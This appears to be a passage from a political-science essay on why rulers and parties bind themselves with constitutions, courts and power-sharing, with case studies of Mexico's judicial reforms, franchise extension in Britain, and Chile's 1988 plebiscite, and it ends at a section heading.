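Elster at first extended his theory from individuals to whole peoples. In 1979 he suggested that regular elections could be the electorate's way of guarding against its own impulsiveness, since voters who could recall politicians at any moment might keep reversing their decisions. In 2000 he called this a mistake and wrote that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". Elections may make a country's policies more stable, but that doesn't show that anyone introduced them for that purpose.

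Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, attributes much of his change of mind to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip. Seip had objected to Elster's earlier book, arguing that political actors try only to restrain others, never themselves. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. He points out that Ulysses had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears. The rowers, unlike Ulysses, had no say in whether they heard the song.

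The making of the American constitution gives Seip some support. Sánchez-Cuenca quotes James Madison's speech at the Philadelphia Convention in 1787. Madison expected that the poor would one day outnumber the comfortable and want a more equal distribution of wealth, and he offered the Senate as a safeguard. He wrote much about the people's passing moods in the *Federalist Papers*, but in this speech he wanted to restrain a future majority whose aims he opposed. Tocqueville thought that Americans also restrained themselves where they gave up little by doing so. Few of them cared for the theatre, and they required a permit to stage a play while allowing great freedom of language elsewhere.

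Elster gives two further reasons why a society is unlike Ulysses. A person has a part that can plan ahead and restrain his impulses, but no group in society has a natural claim to speak for the whole. "Society has neither an ego nor an id," he writes. A person can also hand control to someone else, whereas a society has no outside body that can force it to keep its commitments. Elster makes a partial exception for bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, though even they can only make the consequences of breaking a commitment worse.

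A single ruler is closer to Ulysses, because he has one mind and other people could hold him to his commitment. But the stronger he is, the fewer of them can refuse his order to release him.

Rothwell objects that Elster's later argument sets too strict a standard for what counts as a commitment. In 1979 Elster had accepted that a smoker can bind himself by inviting sarcasm if he relapses, even though he remains free to smoke. A constitution could bind in the same way by deterring breaches, even though people can amend or ignore it. This seems right. For example, a parliament can usually repeal the law that made its central bank independent, but the attempt takes time and alarms lenders.

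### A people divided

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the comparison with Ulysses. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) sets out his objections and then replies to them. Waldron accepts that crowds sometimes panic, but thinks a compulsory delay would deal with this. In his view, the risk of panic does not justify letting judges strike down laws that a majority still wants after it has calmed down.

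Waldron's main point is that a people, unlike Ulysses, contains many sane citizens who disagree in good faith about rights and justice. Ulysses is one man whose judgment is clear before he hears the Sirens and clouded while he hears them. When a later majority rejects what the framers of a constitution wrote, the balance of opinion has changed without anyone losing his reason. Waldron therefore sees no ground for treating the framers' view as the people's real will and the later view as a lapse.

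Waldron also doubts that a court resembles the crew. Ulysses gave his men an exact instruction to carry out, whereas judges must decide what a constitution's broad principles mean in cases the framers never imagined. Waldron compares this to a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. The drinker cannot control what the friend will decide at midnight if, for example, the drinker's child falls ill and nobody else can drive. In Waldron's view, people who leave such decisions to someone else's judgment are no longer governing themselves.

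Stephen Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, defended constitutional limits without assuming that the people are irrational. He argued that a group needs rules about who votes, when, and on what before it can decide anything. These rules give people the power to act, and they would be useless if people could reopen them at every meeting. Consani (2015), in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*, quotes his conclusion that "collective self-binding can be an instrument of collective self-rule". Holmes compared such rules to minimum-wage laws, which may help workers get what they want by preventing them from agreeing to less.

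Waldron replies that choosing a procedure is not precommitment. Ulysses wanted to rule out one particular act, while people who adopt a voting rule may have no idea which decisions it will exclude. Kis answers that procedures are rarely neutral. If people choose an elected assembly over referendums because they think it will decide better, they are ruling out the worse decisions that referendums would have allowed. He adds that Waldron's complaint about judges applies equally to elected representatives, who also use their own judgment, and Waldron does not want to abolish parliaments.

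Kis's argument about representatives is hard to answer, but it concerns whether limits are legitimate, not why powerful people accept them. Holmes's point helps explain why they do. A ruling group may entrench rules about voting and lawmaking because it could not govern without them, so not every constitution should be treated as a sacrifice.

### Which Ulysses to obey

Krzysztof Pelc, in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from his 2025 lecture, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. He gives them one order before the voyage, and they can expect him to give the opposite order during it. In Homer, they have good evidence about which order is wise. The passage that opens Schelling (1980), *The intimate contest for self-command*, describes a beach covered with the bones of men who listened to the Sirens. A judge or a central banker seldom has such plain evidence.

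The crew should not always obey the earlier order. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whose argument Sánchez-Cuenca reports, argues that Ulysses gave his order before he heard the song, whereas governments have usually heard it by the time they bind themselves. Suppose a government plans to stop subsidising a loss-making mine. The miners react violently, and it promises them new subsidies to restore peace. They don't trust the promise, so the government ties its hands to keep the subsidies coming. It has then bound itself under pressure, and whoever enforces the commitment would be keeping a bad policy in place.

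Elster replies that many governments have reason to break their promises even without such pressure, as in Kydland and Prescott's example. Sánchez-Cuenca adds that rulers can learn from experience. A king who has seized property in past wars may dislike the results and bind himself in peacetime. If a ruler's orders conflict, it may therefore be better to follow the one he gave calmly than the one he gave first. But a crew that chooses between Ulysses' orders gains some of his power, and he might not have wanted a crew that could do this.

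### Would they want the rule if they were sure to stay?

One way to distinguish self-binding from binding one's successors is to ask whether the people who make a rule would still want it to be hard to repeal if they knew they would hold power for as long as it lasted. If they would, they distrust their own later choices or need others to trust them; otherwise, they are trying to bind their successors.

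Sánchez-Cuenca compares two constitutional rules, a ban on Sunday trading and a ban on subsidies. The Sunday trading ban fails this test because a government sure of staying in office could keep an ordinary law in force. The subsidy ban passes because the managers of public enterprises would still expect a rescue as long as the government was free to pay for one. An independent central bank also passes, since the government in the inflation example faced no rivals and still gained by giving up control.

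The test can show that rulers had a motive to bind themselves, but not how strong their commitment is. In 1934 the Democratic majority in the US Congress gave President Franklin Roosevelt, also a Democrat, the power to negotiate lower tariffs. Congress had passed a notoriously protectionist tariff law four years earlier, and its members would have faced the same pleas from producers however long the Democrats stayed in power. So the majority had a reason to bind itself. But Congress let the president cut tariffs by no more than half and granted the power for only three years. One Democrat assured the House that it could always take the power back.

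Motives are also hard to observe, and politicians have good reason to present restrictions on their opponents as self-restraint. The timing of a rule is often better evidence than the speeches in its favour. A government that makes the central bank independent in its first year will have to govern under the bank's decisions, while one that expects to lose the next election can pass the same law and leave its opponents to face nearly all of the constraints.

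## The view that limits are insurance against losing office

A government that expects to lose the next election may want limits on power to protect itself as well as to restrict its opponents. A party that has used the police and the courts against its rivals has the most to fear if those rivals gain control of them. Independent judges and an honest electoral body would restrain the party while it governs, but they would also protect it after it loses office.

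The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer applied this reasoning to judges in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994) and in later work with Eric Rasmusen. As Hirschl (2004) summarises their argument in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, a party that expects to keep winning has no reason to give up control of the courts, while a party that may lose wants judges whom its successor cannot use. In Japan, one party governed almost continuously for more than four decades after the Second World War, and judges were less independent than in countries where governments faced a real risk of defeat.

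Tom Ginsburg extended the argument to countries writing new constitutions. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), he describes judicial review, the power of judges to strike down unconstitutional laws, as "insurance" for parties that may lose elections.

### The price of the insurance

Suppose that, without limits, holding power is worth 10 a term to a party. Being out of power costs it 60, because the other side can seize its property, jail its leaders or keep it off the ballot. If limits bind whoever governs, a term is worth 0 to both sides. Let *p* be the party's chance of holding power. A term without limits is then worth, on average,

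10*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 60.

The party prefers limits when this is less than 0, that is, when *p* is below 60/70, or about 86 per cent. Even a party with an 80 per cent chance of governing should therefore want limits, because it would lose 4 a term on average without them. If its chance were 90 per cent, it would gain 3 a term on average without limits and should refuse them. A company or state that was almost certain to keep its lead in AI should also refuse limits if insurance were its only motive.

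The argument holds only if a party loses more from defeat than it gains from victory. If a party lost only 10 by being out of power, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Since two parties' chances add up to 100 per cent, at least one would always be at or above the threshold and have nothing to gain from limits. If a party loses 60 instead, both parties want limits as long as each has more than a 14 per cent chance of winning.

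A party that has just won faces a different choice, because it could take the 10 now and ignore the courts. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, explains why it might hold back. Parties that keep competing can use an independent court to enforce mutual restraint, each obeying it in office so that the others will do the same later. In his model, this restraint lasts only if politics is competitive enough, the judges' doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties dislike risk and care enough about the future.

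The example can show how competition and patience work together. Suppose that one breach destroys the limits for good, and that the party has the same chance of governing in every later term. Let *d* be the weight it puts on the next term, as in the example of the ruler's loan. The party gains 10 now and loses an average of 60 − 70*p* in each later term, so it keeps the limits only if

(60 − 70*p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 10.

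| Chance of governing each term | Average result per term without limits | Lowest *d* at which the party keeps the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −25 | 0.29 |
| 70% | −11 | 0.48 |
| 80% | −4 | 0.71 |
| 85% | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| 90% | +3 | None |

Limits therefore depend on the stronger party. Its weaker rival has more to fear from a breach and needs less patience to respect them.

Moderate judges matter because a party compares how it would fare with the courts and without them. If courts ruled against a party so often that it lost 5 a term because of the limits, its threshold would fall from 86 to 79 per cent.

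A party in power can also change its own chances of winning. A party that would win 60 per cent of fair elections should want limits, but if it could use unchecked power to raise that to 90 per cent, it would do better without them. Courts are therefore poor insurance if the government can rig the vote, so a party that fears defeat also has reason to want an independent electoral body.

### Mexico's ruling party prepares to lose

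Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, the PRI, governed from 1929 and for decades had little need for insurance against losing office. It won support through economic growth and manipulated elections when that was not enough. By the 1990s a debt crisis had damaged the economy, and international observers had made fraud harder. The PRI's official share of the presidential vote fell from 93.6 per cent in 1976 to 71 per cent in 1982 and 48.7 per cent in 1994.

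Ernesto Zedillo, who won the 1994 election as the PRI's candidate, sent Congress a plan to strengthen the courts as soon as he took office. Finkel argues in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* that Zedillo and his allies in the party accepted that the party might lose power, while its hardliners did not. The reform replaced the whole Supreme Court and cut it from 26 justices to 11. Future justices would need approval from two thirds of the Senate instead of a simple majority. A new council took over appointing and disciplining lower federal judges.

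The Court also gained the power to strike down a law for everyone, where previously it could only exempt the person who had sued. In disputes between the federal government, states and cities, it could do this only when the higher level of government had brought the case. These powers matched the PRI's immediate worries, since opposition parties were winning governorships and towns, and the PRI could no longer settle every conflict privately.

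The PRI tried to limit how much the reform would constrain it while it still governed. The Court needed the votes of eight of its eleven justices to strike down a law. Legislators had to challenge a law within 30 days of its publication, which protected everything the PRI had passed before the reform. The Court could not review electoral laws. But the PRI lacked the two thirds of the lower house it needed to amend the constitution, so the conservative National Action Party (PAN) could block the reform. Zedillo had wanted to require 45 per cent of a legislature's members to bring a challenge. The PAN got this lowered to 33 per cent, a share of seats it already held in many northern state legislatures.

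A second reform, in 1996, allowed the Court to review electoral laws and moved the tribunal for electoral disputes from the executive to the judiciary. It also made the Federal Electoral Institute, which ran national elections, independent of the government. Until then the interior minister had chaired the institute's council.

The Court soon ruled against the PRI. In 1998 the party's legislators in the state of Quintana Roo expected it to come first in the next election with less than 40 per cent of the vote, so they passed a law giving the largest party a majority of seats. All eleven justices voted to strike it down. In August 2000 the Court unanimously ordered Zedillo to give Congress secret bank records for an investigation into PRI campaign money, including money for his own campaign, and he complied.

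By then the PRI had lost the presidency to the PAN's Vicente Fox, and it soon used its insurance. In 2001 Fox issued a decree that would have let large companies sell surplus electricity to the state for public use. Members of Congress from the PRI and the left-wing PRD challenged the decree, and in 2002 the Court struck it down by eight to three.

### A new party that felt safe

Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then the PRD mayor of Mexico City, also used the new procedures against Fox. In 2001 he challenged a presidential decree on daylight saving time. The Court ruled that a mayor could not set the time, and a few months later that the president could not either. In September 2024, as president, López Obrador signed a constitutional reform that made every federal judgeship subject to popular election.

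The reform undid many of the changes made in 1994. According to International IDEA's *Judicial reform ushers in new era of popularly elected judges* (2024), the reform replaced the judicial council with a disciplinary tribunal and a separate administrative body. Courthouse News reported that it also cut the Supreme Court to nine justices and shortened their terms from 15 years to 12. López Obrador said that electing judges would reduce corruption and make their selection more democratic.

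His party, Morena, could do this because its coalition had, according to Mexico News Daily, two thirds of the lower house and nearly two thirds of the Senate. Morena needed hardly any votes from outside its coalition, whereas in 1994 the PRI had needed the votes of an opposition party that wanted stronger courts.

AP's *Election observers at the OAS voice serious concerns* (2025) reports that Mexicans elected 881 federal judges and about 1,800 state judges in June 2025. Observers from the Organization of American States found that many voters did not know who the candidates were, and advised other countries in the Americas not to copy the system. More than 10 per cent of ballots were spoiled or blank. Newsday's *Election observers voice serious concerns about Mexico's contentious judicial elections* adds that all nine winning candidates for the Supreme Court had appeared on "cheat sheets"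 that told people how to vote. A New York Times report carried by WLRN (2025) concluded that justices aligned with Morena now dominated the Supreme Court. Party loyalists also controlled the tribunal that can dismiss judges and the court that decides federal election disputes.

In the example's terms, Morena behaved like a party whose chance of governing had risen above 86 per cent. It may also have believed its claims about corruption in the courts, which most Mexicans thought was widespread. But a party that feared losing the next election would have had good reason to hesitate before making it easier for a governing party to capture judges.

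The PRI had insured itself against whichever party came next, but it could not make a later party want the same protection. The insurance lasted about thirty years, until a coalition both felt safe in office and had the votes to amend the constitution. By then the PRI was back in opposition and far weaker than it had been in 2000.

Morena's allies have since stopped it from going further. In March 2026 López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, proposed to cut party funding and change how parties fill their proportional representation seats. The lower house voted 259 to 234 in favour, well short of the two thirds needed. Mexico News Daily's *Time for plan B* explains that the allied Labor and Green parties withheld their votes because they expected the changes to hurt them at elections. This fits the insurance argument, since a small party has reason to protect the rules it depends on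 even when its larger ally is winning. Sheinbaum plans to try again after the 2027 elections, according to The Rio Times' *Sheinbaum to Retry Mexico Election Overhaul* (2026).

The elected judges could still turn out to be independent. José Ramón Cossío, who helped draft the old Supreme Court's reform proposal in the 1990s and later served as a justice, said in September 2026 that they had not yet gained legitimacy and could earn it only through their rulings (Rodríguez, 2026, *A un año de elección judicial*). The Supreme Court passed a test of this kind in 1998, when it ruled against the party that had created it.

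### Insurance or entrenchment

Hirschl accepts that insurance can explain new constitutions written when nobody knows who will win. But he thinks that in many countries an established elite strengthens the courts to keep its advantages. On his "hegemonic preservation" thesis, politicians who are losing ground in elections move decisions to judges who are likely to share their views. Business leaders support them because they want to protect property and markets from the government, and judges support them because they want more influence. Hirschl expects this mainly where the elite controls judicial appointments and can predict how the courts will rule.

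South Africa is his main example. The National Party, which ran the apartheid state, rejected a bill of rights for decades. In 1986, as it became clear that repression could not preserve apartheid, its justice minister asked the country's law commission to study the idea. By 1993 the party was proposing its own charter of rights to restrain a parliament in which it expected to be a minority. It also won a clause protecting property from arbitrary seizure. Its chief negotiator, Roelf Meyer, later said that the party had got what it wanted.

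The timing fits both views, because insurance and preservation both appeal to people who expect to lose power. A party seeking insurance wants courts that will protect any loser, while an elite seeking preservation wants courts that will keep certain policies in place whoever wins. The National Party probably wanted both. White South Africans needed protection as a political minority, and the property clause made it harder to redistribute land that whites had acquired under apartheid.

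Britain's conduct in Africa fits preservation better. For many years Britain refused to write the European Convention on Human Rights into its own law, yet it promoted the same rights in the constitutions of colonies nearing self-government, such as Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya, where they would protect white settlers and foreign investors. This was a clear case of what Elster called binding others. Israel's constitutional reform of 1992 also fits poorly with a theory based on party competition, since leading members of both main parties supported it.

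Neither view easily explains why the African National Congress accepted the South African limits, since it expected to govern. Hirschl suggests that the party wanted to reassure investors and keep money from leaving the country, which is closer to North and Weingast's explanation.

Hirschl counts Mexico's 1994 reform as the PRI's attempt to lock in its influence over the courts. Zedillo did name all eleven new justices, and the 30-day rule protected the PRI's old laws. But Finkel reports that at least four of the justices, including the chief justice, sympathised with the PAN, and the Court ruled unanimously against the PRI within four years. The result was closer to insurance, whatever the PRI had hoped for. Morena's courts look more like Hirschl's description, except that Morena was not in decline. Loyal judges could protect a party after it loses office without protecting its opponents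 while it governs.

### Tests across countries

Ginsburg compared three Asian countries that became democratic at about the same time. In South Korea, three parties of similar strength created a strong constitutional court in 1988. Mongolia's former Communists were powerful but could not dictate terms, and the court set up in 1992 was only partly independent. In Taiwan, a single party controlled the transition, and the court remained fairly weak. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg also used data from Eastern Europe to test whether the strength of the largest legislative party predicted how a country designed its court. He reads the results as support for the insurance argument.

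*Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2014) is the broadest test, covering 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Ginsburg and Versteeg tested the rival explanations in a single statistical model. Country fixed effects removed lasting differences between countries, such as those rooted in their history, so the researchers could study changes within each country. A "spatial lag" accounted for the possibility that countries copy one another. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of constitutional review, and no general evidence for the influence of ideas, federalism or international norms.

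This favours explanations based on political self-interest, but it does not clearly separate insurance from preservation, because declining elites also respond to elections.

*Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts* gives more weight to foreign influence. It covers 172 countries from 1947 to 2019 and uses event history analysis, which estimates how likely a country without such a court is to adopt one at a given time. It finds that the Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe, helped constitutional courts spread quickly. The two results are compatible, since this study concerns specialised constitutional courts, while Ginsburg and Versteeg counted constitutional review of any kind. A party may also want insurance for domestic reasons and take the court's design from foreign advisers.

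The insurance view has more trouble explaining dictatorships. Ginsburg and Versteeg, in *Models of Constitutional Review*, note that nearly three quarters of constitutions in force provide for constitutional review, including those of many non-democracies. A ruler who does not expect to face a real election has little use for insurance against losing one, so he must have other reasons for allowing review, or expect the courts to obey him.

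Adopting a reform is also easier than carrying it out. Argentina's ruling Peronists amended the constitution to strengthen the judiciary in 1994, the same year as Mexico's reform. Finkel's *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s* describes how they then failed to pass the laws needed to put the changes into effect. Her later book compares Argentina, Peru and Mexico. According to a summary from LMU, she found that other pressures can lead a ruling party to begin such reforms, but that it has a strong reason to complete them only when it expects to lose power.

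## The view that limits are concessions to allies and to the threat of revolt

Dictators who can't lose power in an election may still accept councils, legislatures and constitutions that restrict them, because someone could overthrow them. The threat may come from crowds outside the regime, or from the officers and party bosses who put the leader in power. If he promises either group money, he faces the power shift problem, since the group may be dangerous only for a short time and he could stop paying afterwards.

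### Votes instead of promises

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. They argue that the elites feared revolution and could not credibly promise to keep sharing their wealth, because they could stop once the unrest ended. Giving poor people the vote let them set taxes themselves, even when there was no threat of revolt.

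A small example shows when this works. Suppose a country has 80 poor people who each earn 10 a year and 20 rich people who each earn 70. Nobody would set a tax above 50 per cent, because people would then move into untaxed work at home. A 50 per cent tax, shared out equally, leaves each poor person with 16 and each rich person with 46. In a year of unrest, the poor can stage a revolution, which permanently destroys about half the economy. Each poor person then gets 14 a year, and the rich get nothing.

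Suppose also that a coin next year counts as 0.9 of a coin now. An income of 10 a year for ever is then worth 100, counting this year's. Revolution is worth 140 to a poor person and the vote is worth 160. Let *q* be the chance of unrest in any later year. If the elite keeps power but pays as much as it can whenever there is unrest, a poor person gets an extra 6 now and expects an extra 6*q* in each later year. This is worth

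100 + 6 + 6*q* × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 106 + 54*q*.

| Chance of unrest in a later year | Payments during unrest only | Revolution | The vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111.4 | 140 | 160 |
| 40% | 127.6 | 140 | 160 |
| 70% | 143.8 | 140 | 160 |

Payments can prevent a revolution only if *q* is at least 34/54, or about 63 per cent. In general, let *y* be a poor person's income without transfers, *T* the largest yearly transfer, *r* the yearly income after a revolution and *d* the weight on next year. Promises fail and the vote works when

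*y* + *T*(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)) < *r* < *y* + *T*.

The elite would rather pay, since payments cost it nothing in calm years. It gives up the vote only when money is not enough.

Oddly, this implies that poor people who are always ready to revolt are less likely to get the vote, because the elite will have to go on paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Bismarck gave workers a welfare state while landowners and industrialists kept control of the government. Britain and France, where labour movements were weaker, extended the franchise.

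A later correction by Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) concerns the proposition that contains this condition, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020). The example shows one difficulty with the simple version. Suppose the chance of unrest is 40 per cent and the poor expect to get the vote the next time it breaks out. A payment now, together with that prospect, is worth about 153 to them, so they will accept it and the elite will put off reform. But if the elite always puts off reform, its payments are worth only 127.6 and the poor will revolt, so neither policy is stable. At 10 per cent, a payment now and the vote next time are worth only about 134, so the elite has to grant the vote at once and the problem disappears.

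### Whether fear extended the vote

The timing of reform in Britain and Sweden supports the argument. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons was mostly hostile. In 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, Parliament passed a reform that made workers the majority in every urban constituency. In Sweden, Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 and gave way the next year, after labour protests and revolutions abroad frightened them.

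One piece of Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence is weaker than it looks. They quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as telling Parliament that he proposed reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, found that the quotation combines two statements from different occasions and gets some of the words wrong. He also argues that Grey used "revolution" to mean a wholesale change to the electoral system, including universal suffrage, not an uprising. Even if Osborne is right about the word, the danger of disorder was real, and riots broke out when the House of Lords rejected the reform bill in October 1831.

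The 1832 Reform Act fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model badly for another reason. It raised the electorate to 813,000 but left some 23 million people without a vote. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor in a minority has no value as a commitment, because the rich still set the taxes. A writer in the radical newspaper *Poor Man's Guardian* gave a better description in 1831, in an article reprinted by Osborne. He imagined a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each, pays the five strongest and cleverest in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The government was likewise buying off the middle class, whose support made the workers dangerous.

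The reforms of 1867 and 1884 fit this view better. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and the tax system became more progressive. In 1870 the government also committed itself to schooling for every child. But Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, doubt that fear of revolt explains such peaceful reforms. They argue that extending the vote was less of a sacrifice than the example implies, because much of the elite stood to gain when politicians could no longer win with favours to small groups and had to offer things that benefit everyone, such as clean water.

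Extending the vote also commits the elite only if they cannot take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that they cannot, because excluding people is hard once they have formed parties. France was an exception. The revolution of 1848 brought in universal male suffrage, but a law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the year after. New voters need some way to defend their rights after the unrest has ended.

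### Why supporters want a leader they can remove

A leader's own supporters face a similar problem, since he needs them most before he wins. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models leaders who fight for control of an island. The ruler collects 90 a year. A challenger arrives every five years on average, and each side brings captains with their troops. In the main example, both sides have 30 captains, so each has an even chance of winning.

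Fighting costs a captain 5, so he will fight only if being on the winning side is worth at least 10 to him. Given later battles and the captain's preference for money now, the leader has to promise each captain 2.5 a year. He pays out 75 in all and keeps 15.

Once the leader has won, his position is worth 100 to him if he keeps paying his captains. If he pays nobody, he enjoys the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and defeats him, which is worth 360. The captains can foresee this, so they cannot trust him just because they could desert him at the next battle. They need a way to depose him at once.

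Myerson compares three kinds of leader by what happens when one of them cheats a captain.

| Leader | Response to cheating one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | That captain leaves, and the others never find out | About 12 |
| With a weak court | All the captains desert at the next challenge | About 16 |
| With a strong court | The captains depose him at once | About 38 |

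The court lets captains learn how the leader has treated the others and gives them an occasion to act together. Courtiers can infer that something is wrong even from one member's unexplained absence. When leaders with strong courts compete, each brings 30 captains, and an absolute leader cannot recruit anyone against a force that size.

Before the battle, then, an ambitious leader should want a court that can remove him. Once he is safely in power, the leader in the example would prefer to keep about 23 captains, and only the court stops him from dropping the rest. A weak court is worth less when challenges are rarer, because mass desertion at the next battle is a more distant threat. If a leader may go decades without a challenge, his supporters can trust him only if they can remove him in the meantime.

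The court protects its own members but not necessarily anyone else. A leader can cheat people whom his courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. The courtiers may also want to keep their circle small. If they all shared power equally, they would settle on 18 captains in the example instead of 30, because each newcomer would take a full share.

Stalin, who killed many of his own courtiers, is an awkward case for this theory. Myerson answers that such tyrants trap supporters who misjudged them during their rise, then spread enough suspicion to stop the rest from uniting against them. This is plausible, but it means that a leader can escape his court's control after he has used it to win. The Soviet party elite gained secure privileges only after Stalin's death.

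A leader's supporters may enforce a written constitution, including rules that were never meant to benefit them. If he swore to respect it while recruiting them, they may treat a breach as a sign that he will cheat them too, and remove him.

### Allies who can see and allies who can strike

In Myerson's model, the captains know when the leader has cheated them. Real allies are often less sure, because dictators work in secret. If an ally's share of the oil money falls, the price of oil may have dropped or the ruler may be keeping more for himself. The ally has to be willing to rebel to deter cheating, but if he rebels on suspicion, he may start a war over a misunderstanding.

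Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that parties, legislatures and advisory councils let allies check what the ruler is doing, through regular meetings and fixed procedures. Allies then have less reason to rebel over a rumour. A ruler who intends to keep his side of the bargain also gains, because he is less likely to face a coup he did nothing to provoke.

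But Boix and Svolik argue that power-sharing works only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. If the ruler becomes too strong for them, knowing about his breaches does them little good. The council may keep meeting, and he may even let it record his breaches, but he can ignore it because nobody will punish him.

Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, and so strengthen his potential challengers. A defence minister with authority over troops restrains him more than a member of a parliament that meets twice a year to approve his decisions.

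The same access makes a coup easier. Paine calls this the threat-enhancing effect of sharing power, so he does not think sharing power clearly solves the commitment problem. The power that lets allies trust a ruler may also let them replace him, so he has to weigh the risk of a revolt by allies who distrust him against the risk of a coup by allies he has strengthened.

According to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025), there is limited support for the theory that legislatures stabilise dictatorships, partly because nobody can measure commitment directly. Strong regimes may also be the ones that can safely hold a legislature.

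### A line that everyone can see

People strong enough to stop a ruler may still fail because each waits for the others. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. The problem is hard because a ruler seldom harms everyone at once.

Suppose two groups each have 8 units of property, and the ruler takes 6 from one of them. If both groups resist, he falls and the robbed group gets its property back, but each group loses 1 unit by resisting. If only one group resists, it still loses 1 unit and the ruler stays. The group he didn't rob can keep its 8 units by doing nothing, and he may offer it a share of what he took.

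That group might still resist if it expects to be next. Without a pact between them, each group might have an even chance of being robbed in every later year, and so lose 3 a year on average. Giving up 1 now to keep the pact is then worthwhile for all but the most short-sighted. But both groups have to agree on when the ruler has gone too far, as an English king's opponents did after 1688.

A clear rule gives citizens the same signal at the same time. Weingast concludes that democracy is stable only when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, which they will if they expect citizens to react together. The rule does not have to be especially wise or fair to do this. People can argue for years about whether a president has broken a rule against abusing his office, but if his term ends on a fixed date, everyone knows when he has overstayed.

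### Four commanders in Chile

On 11 September 1973 the commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew President Salvador Allende and formed a junta. Augusto Pinochet commanded the army, by far the largest service, and by the end of 1974 he had taken the title of president. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), the political scientist Robert Barros drew on the junta's own records to argue that the other commanders limited Pinochet from early on and that the regime's constitution ended up binding it. He disagreed with the many observers who had come to see the regime as Pinochet's personal dictatorship.

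The most important limit was a decree of June 1974. It gave Pinochet executive power but left lawmaking and constitutional change to the junta, which could act only if all four commanders agreed. Each commander therefore had a veto, as well as armed forces under his command. Barros traces the unanimity rule to the independence of the services. The navy and air force had their own officers and traditions, and they did not want to take orders from an army general.

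The rule protected the services better than it protected any one commander. Gustavo Leigh, who led the air force, opposed Pinochet's growing power and called for a timetable for returning to civilian rule. In July 1978 Pinochet removed him with the support of the navy and police commanders, and most of the air force's generals left too. But the air force kept its seat, and Leigh's successor, Fernando Matthei, inherited his veto.

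The junta then wrote a constitution. An advisory council under a former president, Jorge Alessandri, had proposed a five-year transition with an appointed congress. The commanders chose a longer transition and kept lawmaking for themselves. Pinochet would serve as president for eight years from March 1981. Before his term ended, the four commanders would nominate a candidate for the next term, and voters would accept or reject the nominee in a plebiscite. If voters rejected the nominee, Pinochet would stay for one more year, hold competitive elections and hand over to the winner.

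Pinochet gave up his own seat in the junta to another army general, whom he could replace at will. An amendment during the transition needed the agreement of all four services and then voters' approval, so Pinochet could block any change to the timetable but could not make one alone. If no amendment passed, his term would run out.

In 1980 this may not have seemed a large sacrifice. The plebiscite was eight years away, and Pinochet had reason to think he would win it. The government had put the constitution to a vote that September, under emergency rule and without an electoral register, and announced that 67 per cent had approved. If it could run the next vote the same way, the date would hardly bind him.

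### The ruling of 1985 and the vote of 1988

The Constitutional Tribunal removed that possibility. The constitution had created this court of seven judges and required it to review certain basic laws before they took effect. Three of its members came from the Supreme Court, and Pinochet, the junta and a security council dominated by the military chose the other four, so the opposition did not control it.

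In 1985 the junta sent the Tribunal a bill to set up an independent electoral court. The court would start work only with the first congressional elections, so it would not oversee the plebiscite. In September the judges ruled four to three that the electoral court had to oversee the plebiscite too. The majority thought a vote on who would govern the country needed the same guarantees as any other election. The regime then passed laws on voter registration, political parties and the conduct of the vote. Registration opened in February 1987, and more than seven million people enrolled.

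The Tribunal had no troops, but Pinochet could lawfully overrule it only by amending the constitution, which required the other commanders' agreement. The ruling also made cheating easier to detect, because the opposition could now send observers to polling stations and add up the results for itself.

In August 1988 the commanders nominated Pinochet, although some had said they would prefer a civilian. On 5 October about 56 per cent of valid votes went against him. The government published early figures that showed him ahead and then held back further results for hours, while the opposition's own count showed him losing. Sergio Onofre Jarpa, a leading right-wing politician who had supported him, conceded on television that night.

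The other commanders went to the presidential palace after midnight. On his way in, Matthei told reporters that the opposition seemed to have won. Matthei later said that Pinochet then asked the commanders to sign a document giving him extraordinary powers, and that they refused. Pinochet accepted the result. Patricio Aylwin, an opposition leader, won the election of December 1989 and took office on 11 March 1990.

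### Who could enforce the date

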